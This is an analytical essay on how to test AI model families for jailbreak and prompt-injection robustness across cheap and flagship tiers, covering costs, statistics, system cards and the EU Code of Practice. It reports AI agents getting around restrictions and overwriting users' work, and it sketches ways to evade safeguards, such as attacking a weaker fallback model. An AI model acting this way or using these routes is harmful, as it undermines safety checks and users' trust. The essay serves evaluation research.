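Small models were sometimes informative even when their answers were no better than chance. This suggests that a small model could give useful results even if every attack on it succeeds. A researcher could measure the probability the model assigns to a refusal, rather than count refusals, and see which training data raises that probability.

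Khaddaj and colleagues did not measure safety, though, so their result may not carry over to defences. Their datasets differed widely, and one came entirely from Wikipedia, but two candidate sets of refusal examples might be so similar that tests on a small model couldn't rank them reliably. Loss is also an average over ordinary text, while an attacker looks for the few prompts on which the model does worst.

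## What low-budget research on small models can claim

Many researchers can't afford to repeat a safety study on a developer's largest model. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present an automated attacker that tries 132 ways of wording a prompt injection and then rewrites the ones that fail. They compared it with three other attackers on Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B. They left out stronger models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. Even on Haiku, they used only 97 of the benchmark's 949 scenarios.

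### The cost of testing each tier

The price gap between Anthropic's small models and Opus has grown. Anthropic's small model until October 2026 was Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at a quarter of the price of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the new model at a fortieth of the Opus price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The old gap was closer to fivefold for the same text, because Haiku 4.5 split it into fewer tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, measured about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new model.

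OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic does for Haiku 5.5. Their top-tier models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also cost the same, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026).

Damianakis and Psounis report how many times each attacker ran the Haiku agent, but not how many tokens it used. The table is based on an assumed 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per run. AutoPI's full search took 44,500 runs. The four attackers, including AutoPI in two modes, took about 117,000 runs in total.

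| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | AutoPI's full search | All four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $67 | $175 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,335 | $3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,670 | $7,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $5,340 | $14,000 |

Adding Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra to the study would therefore have cost about $21,000, and running them on all 949 scenarios would have cost roughly ten times as much. The true costs could be much higher or lower, since agents resend their growing conversation at every step and large models may produce longer reasoning.

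Cost is a good reason not to repeat a whole adaptive study on the large model, but it is rarely a good reason not to test that model at all. Sending 300 plain requests and 300 jailbreaks to Fable 5.2, with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each, would cost about $22. Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait in a batch, which suits a fixed list of prompts but not an attacker that has to see each answer before writing the next attempt.

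### What a small model can establish

An attack that works on a small model proves that the small model has that weakness. This is worth knowing in itself, because customers use small models for a great deal of work. To find out whether a larger sibling shares the weakness, researchers can replay their successful attacks on it. At most about one in ten of the attacks that had broken Haiku 4.5 also broke Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. If one in ten carries over, the chance that at least one of 30 attacks works is

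1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

Thirty agent runs on Fable 5.2 would cost about $4. If only one in fifty of the attacks that work on the small model also works on the large one, 30 attempts have a 45% chance of producing at least one success, so 30 failures don't show that the large model is safe. The attacks should also differ from each other, because 30 rewordings of one trick will tend to fail together.

If a search finds no safety problems in a small model, researchers can't conclude anything from that about other models in the same family. For example, browser attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 5 but succeeded about 30% of the time on Mythos 5.

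Small models are useful for comparing methods because they fail often enough to reveal differences. The table of AutoPI results gives the share of scenarios that each attacker broke on Qwen, using roughly equal compute, and the number it broke on Haiku, which is more robust.

| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 5 of 97 |
| AutoPI, reworking one known attack | 68.2% | 6 of 97 |
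| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5 of 97 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 6 of 97 |

Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate on Haiku was 20% to 50% higher than those of the other attackers. But the difference is only one or two scenarios, and the attackers had from 30 to 601 attempts at each scenario. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 6 in 97 from 5 in 97 would take about 8,000 scenarios per attacker, if the results were independent. The Haiku test therefore can't confirm or overturn the ranking of attackers found on Qwen.

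A ranking found on one weak model is also little evidence about another model in the same family unless the lead is large. When Chang and colleagues repeated training runs with the same model size and data, a lead of 10 to 20 percentage points in one run reversed in another a quarter of the time. Testing several small models would show whether the lead is at least stable among them.

Small open-weight models are often the only practical choice for research on mechanisms. Haiku and Luna are cheap, but outsiders can't inspect their parameters. Outsiders are also losing the ability to train a defence into OpenAI's models, because the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. A study of a small open-weight model can show that a mechanism exists in that model and how it works. Steering vectors that still work in larger models suggest that some mechanisms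 recur across sizes, but they don't show how often a mechanism fails in the larger model.

A defence that works on a small model is worth trying on a larger one, but researchers have to measure how often it fails on the larger model and how much it reduces that model's performance on ordinary tasks.

Small-model studies give the weakest support to claims about the failure rate of the largest model in a family. Researchers can reasonably state that rate only if they also run some tests on that model.

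### Predicting a rate and checking it

A cheap study could predict the large model's failure rate under jailbreaks in four steps:

1. Send the same 300 harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks, to at least three smaller models in the family. Calculate how far the jailbreaks shift each model's log-odds of failure.
2. Send only the plain requests to the large model.
3. Add the average shift to the large model's plain log-odds, and publish the predicted rate and its range.
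4. Send the jailbreaks to the large model and compare the result with the prediction.

Testing two small models wouldn't be enough to predict how a larger one behaves, because vulnerability in some families peaks at a middle size. Even three models don't support a good prediction if their shifts are very different. Few commercial families have enough tiers to test three models and predict a fourth. Anthropic sells four, but one of them, Fable, has extra safeguards that complicate the comparison.

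Publishing a prediction before the result is known prevents researchers from choosing a formula that fits the result. On Pal's data, different formulas could give predictions for the same model that differed by more than a factor of four.

Suppose that the average shift is 2.3 and the large model fails six of the 300 plain requests, or 2%. The prediction is

ln(0.02 / 0.98) + 2.3 = −1.59, or about 17%

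With only six failures behind the plain rate, this prediction is imprecise. In log-odds, the standard error of a rate p measured on n requests is

1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

A 2% rate measured on 300 plain requests has a standard error of 0.41 in log-odds, which gives the prediction a 95% range of 8% to 31%. Running 1,200 plain requests, which costs about $43 on Fable 5.2, narrows the range to 12–23% if the rate is still 2%. Both ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the shift itself.

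The final check has a margin of error too. For a measured rate p, the 95% margin is about

±1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

If 5% of 300 jailbreak attempts succeed, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. That range is clearly below the predicted 12–23%, so the researchers should report that the method failed.

If none of the 300 succeeds, the margin formula gives zero, which is misleading. A better approach is to ask which true rate would produce no failures only 5% of the time:

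(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The researchers can then claim that the rate is probably below 1%.

These margins assume 300 separate prompts. Trying 30 prompts ten times each gives less information, because tries at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If m is the number of tries per prompt and r is the correlation between them, the equivalent number of independent tries is

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

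If results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 300 tries spread evenly over 30 prompts give only about as much information as 55 independent tries, and the margin of error on a measured rate of 5% grows from 2.5 to almost 6 percentage points.

The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Pal calculates that a false-positive rate above about 1.8% could account for every success recorded against the most robust models on plain requests. When there are only six apparent failures, a person can read them all in a few minutes. The researchers should also read a random sample of the apparent refusals, in case the judge missed some failures.

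The models' settings should match as well. By default, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 think at medium effort, while Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 think at high effort. A researcher who compares, for example, Haiku 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 at their default settings is therefore changing both the model and the amount of thinking.

For fixed prompts, the final check measures the large model's rate directly and more precisely than the prediction did, so the prediction is useful mainly if it lets researchers skip other, more expensive tests. Someone who finds that the method works for two sets of jailbreaks might reasonably use it for a third. But success with fixed jailbreaks would be little reason to trust the method for adaptive attacks, which succeed partly because they suit a particular model.

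For adaptive attacks, a random sample of scenarios is a better check. Running AutoPI's full search on 20 of the 97 scenarios would cost about $550 on Opus 5.5. If AutoPI broke none of the 20, the share of all scenarios it could break on Opus could still be as high as 14%, more than double the 6% it broke on Haiku. The sample could therefore show that Opus was much more vulnerable than Haiku, but not that it was safer.

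### What to report

Pal's study is a good example of low-budget research. Pal ran the small models on a free Google Colab graphics processor and used Google's free tier for the Gemini models. From that experience, Pal recommends six practices:

1. Report the success rate under jailbreaks with its margin of error, next to the rate on plain requests. Add the log-odds shift when comparing models of different strength.
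2. Report the judge's error rates for each model, based on a sample checked by people, and show how correcting for them changes the conclusions.
3. Report how many replies were incoherent, along with the raw counts and the number of valid replies.
4. Use the same decoding settings for every model and the same hosting company throughout. Run hosted models at least three times, and record their names and the test dates.
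5. Don't use a model's size as a substitute for evidence of safety. Look at its training history and the developer's safety reports.
6. Record where the tester was, and confirm it from the internet address.

The fourth practice isn't fully possible with every commercial model. Pal suggests always picking the most probable token, as some benchmarks do, but researchers can't change Haiku 5.5's temperature setting. They can only leave it at the default and repeat the test. Recording dates is easy, and it's important because companies withdraw old models. Google had retired all of its Gemini 1.5 models before Pal's study.

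The advice about location has the least support. Pal sent the same jailbreaks through five cities and detected no difference, but the test could have missed a shift of five to eight percentage points in any one city. Most requests also went through a gateway that may have hidden the city from the company running the model.

The list would be more useful for comparing models in the same family if researchers also stated how many attempts they made at each goal and which safeguards outside the model were switched on.

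### Small public versions of large models

Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to provide better small models for research. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a company would have to publish an "analog" with 0.5–5% as many parameters. The analog would have a similar architecture and the same training data, and would be distilled from the large model. Anyone could download it under a permissive licence, along with the training scripts or equivalent documentation and a general description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary or supported by incentives in its first year and mandatory after that.

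The main attraction is that outsiders could study the internals of a model with a known relationship to a commercial product. Upadhyay and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models as a precedent, counting more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from them.

They estimate that an analog with 8B parameters would cost $92,759:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | $70,053 |
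| Distillation from the frontier model | $12,290 |
| Safety training | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | $1,813 |

This estimate is probably far too low. It allows 5,700 hours on one graphics processor for training from scratch. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and a modern processor might do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. At that speed, 5,700 hours would cover about 170 billion tokens for an ordinary 8B model. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, and the proposal requires the same data. Training on ten trillion tokens would cost about $4 million at the same hourly price. That is about 4% of the frontier training budget implied by the proposal, not the 0.1% that Upadhyay and colleagues give, though a large AI company could still afford it.

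A more serious problem is that a separately trained analog may not be vulnerable to the same attacks as the frontier model. Three quarters of the estimated cost is for a new pretraining run, and Chang and colleagues found that separate runs shared only 61% of their reliable jailbreaks, even when the models were the same size. The analog would also be 20 to 200 times smaller. It could easily lack some of the frontier model's weaknesses and have many of its own, so a low failure rate on the analog would be poor evidence that the frontier model was safe.

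Distillation might reduce this problem, although Angell and colleagues' experiments suggest that it may add little between models of the same family.

The objection is weaker against research on mechanisms and defences, which is what Upadhyay and colleagues mainly have in mind. Even for that research, the steering experiments compared models that differed in size by at most a factor of nine, less than half the smallest gap the proposal allows. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours of frontier models may not appear in an analog, and that research on transfer is still early.

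They also acknowledge that attackers could use an analog to develop jailbreaks, and suggest a security review before release. How much an analog helps researchers and attackers find the large model's weaknesses depends on how well attacks carry over to that model, which is uncertain. Even if they carry over badly, the analog could still be useful for studying mechanisms.

Companies could measure how closely an analog matches the large model before anyone relies on it. A developer could send 3,000 jailbreaks to both models, sample 20 replies to each, and publish how closely the failures matched. Running the large model's part of this test would cost about $2,200 at Fable 5.2's prices. Upadhyay and colleagues leave measures of fidelity to future work, but including them in the requirement would answer much of the strongest objection.

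Cheaper access to the large models would be better for research on attacks and failure rates. At Fable 5.2's prices, $92,759 would buy about 770,000 agent runs, enough to repeat the four-attacker comparison six times. Anthropic says academic and research discounts "may be available". But such access wouldn't let researchers look inside the models, which is the main advantage of an analog.

Discounts alone might not be enough, because safety filters can block legitimate research. Damianakis and Psounis used Opus 5.5 to label the techniques in their successful attacks, and the provider's filter blocked 5.2% of those requests. When they compared how varied each attacker's methods were, they therefore had to leave out about 10% of PIMiner's successes on Qwen and 5% of Climbing the Hill's.

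## How developers and regulators decide which tier to test

Developers also have limited testing budgets and tend to spend the most on their most capable model. They then argue that if this model is safe enough to release, weaker models are too. Whether that argument works depends on why the strongest model is safe.

### Reasoning down from the flagship

Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 only automated tests for biological-weapons risk, because the model was not more capable than the company's best existing models. It left out expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic did the same for Opus 5, reasoning that it does not go beyond Mythos 5. It also judged the risk of Opus 5 acting against people's intentions to be very low, partly because the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5.

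Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, similarly requires it to publish a risk analysis of a new model if that model is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed. A new small tier will rarely meet that condition. Anthropic still tested the refusals, resistance to prompt injection and general behaviour of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 directly, and skipped mainly the expensive capability tests.

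OpenAI has moved towards testing more tiers. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 focused on two main models and put the results for the others in an appendix. The GPT-5.6 card covers all three tiers in many tests, but some of the most informative results are only for Sol.

| Published GPT-5.6 results | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, known injections, destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
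| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological design tests | Yes | No | No |
| Long searches for flaws in widely used software | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasts of violations in real use | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluations by five named outside organisations | Yes | No | No |

It is easy to state a result from one tier as a claim about the whole family. OpenAI states in its introduction that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks. The simulation it reports for this behaviour used only Sol, and OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts is part of the cause. Luna might be less persistent, or equally persistent but clumsier. In the later test of whether models respect warnings, Luna got around restrictions only somewhat less often than Sol, so it seems to share the problem to some degree.

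### When the argument is sound

Developers can reasonably apply a large model's safety results to its smaller siblings when the large model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. A less capable model probably lacks that ability too, even if it refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tested Sol by having it attack widely used, hardened software for several days at a time with a great deal of computing power. Sol found promising flaws but produced no working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on a set of 63 hacking challenges.

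OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both cybersecurity and biology, the first time that smaller members of a family had reached the High threshold in any category. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI made the rating as a precaution, and further laboratory studies could change it. Once a model reaches High, the case for releasing it depends on refusals, filters and monitoring, and a smaller model may be worse at refusing or have weaker filters.

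An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that the chance of a dangerous request getting useful help is

compliance rate × ability to help

If the large model complies with 1% of harmful requests and is able to help with 60% of those, it actually helps with 0.6% of all harmful requests. A small model that complies with 4% and is able to help with 40% of those actually helps with 1.6%, so the less capable model is more dangerous. But if the large model were able to help with only 0.5% of harmful requests, a small model that was no more capable could help with at most 0.5%, even if it never refused.

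OpenAI tested High-level refusals on each tier, and the three models' scores on severe biological requests were within 0.01 of one another. For the monitoring system that checks conversations as they happen, OpenAI reports catch rates of 94.8% on biology test cases and 80.6% on cybersecurity ones, but doesn't give separate figures for each model. Luna's rates could be lower because, unlike Sol and Terra, it has no activation classifiers to pass suspicious conversations to this system.

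Small tiers have crossed these thresholds quickly, so a developer can't keep assuming that its cheapest tier is too weak to be dangerous. In October 2025, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 "rule-out" tests, automated checks that a model is well below a threshold, because it belonged to a smaller class of model. It passed, and Anthropic released it under a lighter safety standard than the larger models in its family. A year later, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 with filters to block help with known biological weapons.

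Low capability also doesn't prevent ordinary accidents. Luna overwrote users' changes more often than Sol did, and deleting the wrong file takes no special skill. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models but still rated its alignment risk as very low, partly because the model almost never succeeded at hidden harmful tasks. That result is reassuring about deliberate sabotage, but it is little help in predicting how the model will treat a user's files.

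Testing only the smallest model would be no better, because no tier is reliably the most vulnerable to injection attacks. Browser attacks succeeded far more often on Mythos 5 than on Sonnet 5, and the GPT-5.6 tiers ranked differently on different injection tests.

### When it is unclear which model is more capable

An argument from ability holds only if the reference model is more capable in the relevant area. This was hard to establish for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

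| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions answered correctly | 59% | 56% |
| Anthropic's index of general capability | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Complete exploits of a browser engine | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on its automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. But it concluded that Mythos 5 was stronger at the kind of work needed to develop new biological weapons. The main evidence was an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. It produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, having spent much of its time checking its own work.

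This is plausible but thin evidence. If both models had the same chance of finishing, one success by Mythos 5 and two failures by Opus would still happen up to 15% of the time. Mythos 5 also did slightly better on most measures when the models had to improve on earlier attempts at an RNA design task, which supports Anthropic's view. But Anthropic gave this conclusion as the reason for not running trials with human participants, and the cheaper tests can't show whether those trials are unnecessary when two models are this close.

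The gap in cybersecurity was clearer. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on the browser test and Opus 4.8 produced two, so Mythos 5 is a reasonable upper limit for both. A developer should therefore compare its models separately for each risk rather than rely on a general ranking.

Price complicates the comparison further, since an attacker with a fixed budget can try a cheap model many more times. Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. If Haiku succeeded at some attack 2% of the time, 40 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability

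1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

Opus would need a 55% success rate on its single try to match that. Repeated attempts help most where the attacker can easily check each one, as with a software exploit. They help much less with a biological weapon, where every failed attempt takes laboratory time. Attempts also tend to fail together, so 55% is an upper estimate. Still, a flagship model that is more capable on each attempt may have no advantage if the attacker spends the same amount on either model.

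### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

European regulators have made reasoning from larger models to smaller ones a formal rule. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

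Some small tiers may fall below that threshold. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross the threshold at roughly 110 billion parameters, counting only its own training run.

For models that are covered, a developer can argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The Code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received the report. The developer must know the reference model well, a condition that is presumed met if the developer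 made it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee a materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk.
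3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. In return, the European Commission exempts the model from independent outside evaluation of that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to make routine updates to its report every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to publish summaries for such models either.

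The rule suits model families well. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

The evidence requirement is weak because the developer has to measure the new model's abilities but, for tendencies and safeguards, only has to know of no important difference. A developer that has never tested its small model against attacks will not know of any. The Code separately requires developers to test safeguards against jailbreaks, more thoroughly the more the case for release depends on them, and the exemptions appear to leave that duty in place. But the Code also lets developers avoid repeating assessments that are still appropriate, so a developer could argue that its tests of the flagship cover the small model too. The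 AI Office could close this gap by asking for jailbreak results from the small model itself whenever the reference model is safe because of its safeguards.

Real model families would not always qualify easily. Luna is known to lack the activation classifiers that Sol has, so OpenAI would have to argue that Luna's lower ability makes up for the difference. Anthropic would have to argue that Opus 5's increase in virology score was too small to matter.

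If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone finds a serious flaw in its safeguards, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. A small model could go out of date before its developer had to finish testing it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 and had a GPT-6 Luna by October.

The rule also doesn't cover most everyday failures. An agent leaking one user's emails after a prompt injection would not normally count as a systemic risk, so developers can't cite the Code as a reason to skip injection tests on a small tier.

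### Products that switch between models

Some products switch models without the user choosing to. OpenAI moved GPT-5 users to mini versions when they reached their usage limit. It also used a router that sent each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the question's difficulty and the user's wording. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the share of questions sent to each model could change even when the models did not.

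For ordinary users, the product's failure rate is an average of the models' rates:

product rate = w · p_small + (1 − w) · p_large

Here w is the share of requests that go to the small model. Suppose a coding product used Sol until the user reached a limit, then Luna for the remaining 30% of tasks (w = 0.3). In OpenAI's test of destructive actions, Sol overwrote users' work in 17% of cases and Luna in 27%, so the product's overall rate would be 20%. Testing only Sol would understate that rate by three percentage points.

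An attacker who knows that the small model is easier to jailbreak can use up the limit on purpose and attack only that model, so an average across both models would understate the risk. Switching models in the middle of a conversation may create another weakness, because the large model may already have partly complied with a harmful request before the small one takes over. Tests that start a new conversation with each model would not reveal this weakness.

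OpenAI's option to retry a request on a less capable model when Sol's cybersecurity filters block it raises a different problem. The requests that reach the fallback model this way are far from typical. Suppose that 1% of all requests are harmful, and that the filter blocks 80% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. The harmful share of blocked requests is then

0.8% / (0.8% + 0.99%) ≈ 45%

If users retried every request that the flagship's filters blocked, nearly half of the retries reaching the fallback model would be harmful, compared with one in a hundred requests in ordinary use. A developer should therefore test the fallback model on these blocked requests.

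Offering a weaker fallback model can still be a sensible compromise if that model is below the danger threshold, because it can help a legitimate user without giving an attacker much. That reasoning would not apply to Luna or Terra, which are both rated High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI's real-time monitoring covers them too.

### The cost of testing every tier

Repeating every test on every tier would be expensive. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without being redesigned. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU hour, the search would cost about $1 million. The best jailbreak it found initially let an attacker solve 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to zero. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month.

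Developers and regulators can add computing power more easily than expert testers. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and few organisations have people who can do that. The European Commission suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk. Testing three tiers instead of one would either take three times as much expert time or leave each tier with a third as much.

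Testing the flagship first also makes technical sense. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that broke Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models, while those that broke Haiku 4.5 seldom worked on Opus. Attacks developed against the strongest model are therefore useful for testing the whole family. Fixes to shared training data or monitoring can also help every tier.

The cost argument is much weaker for automated tests, because at list prices, running the same test on Haiku 5.5 as well as Opus 5.5 adds about 2.5% to the bill. A developer can afford to run refusal, injection and destructive-action tests on every tier, and to replay its best flagship attacks on the smaller models. It also needs some attacks designed for each small model, because replayed attacks can miss weaknesses that the flagship doesn't have. Even a few days of expert red-teaming on the small tier would be worthwhile, especially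 if that tier serves most of the product's users.
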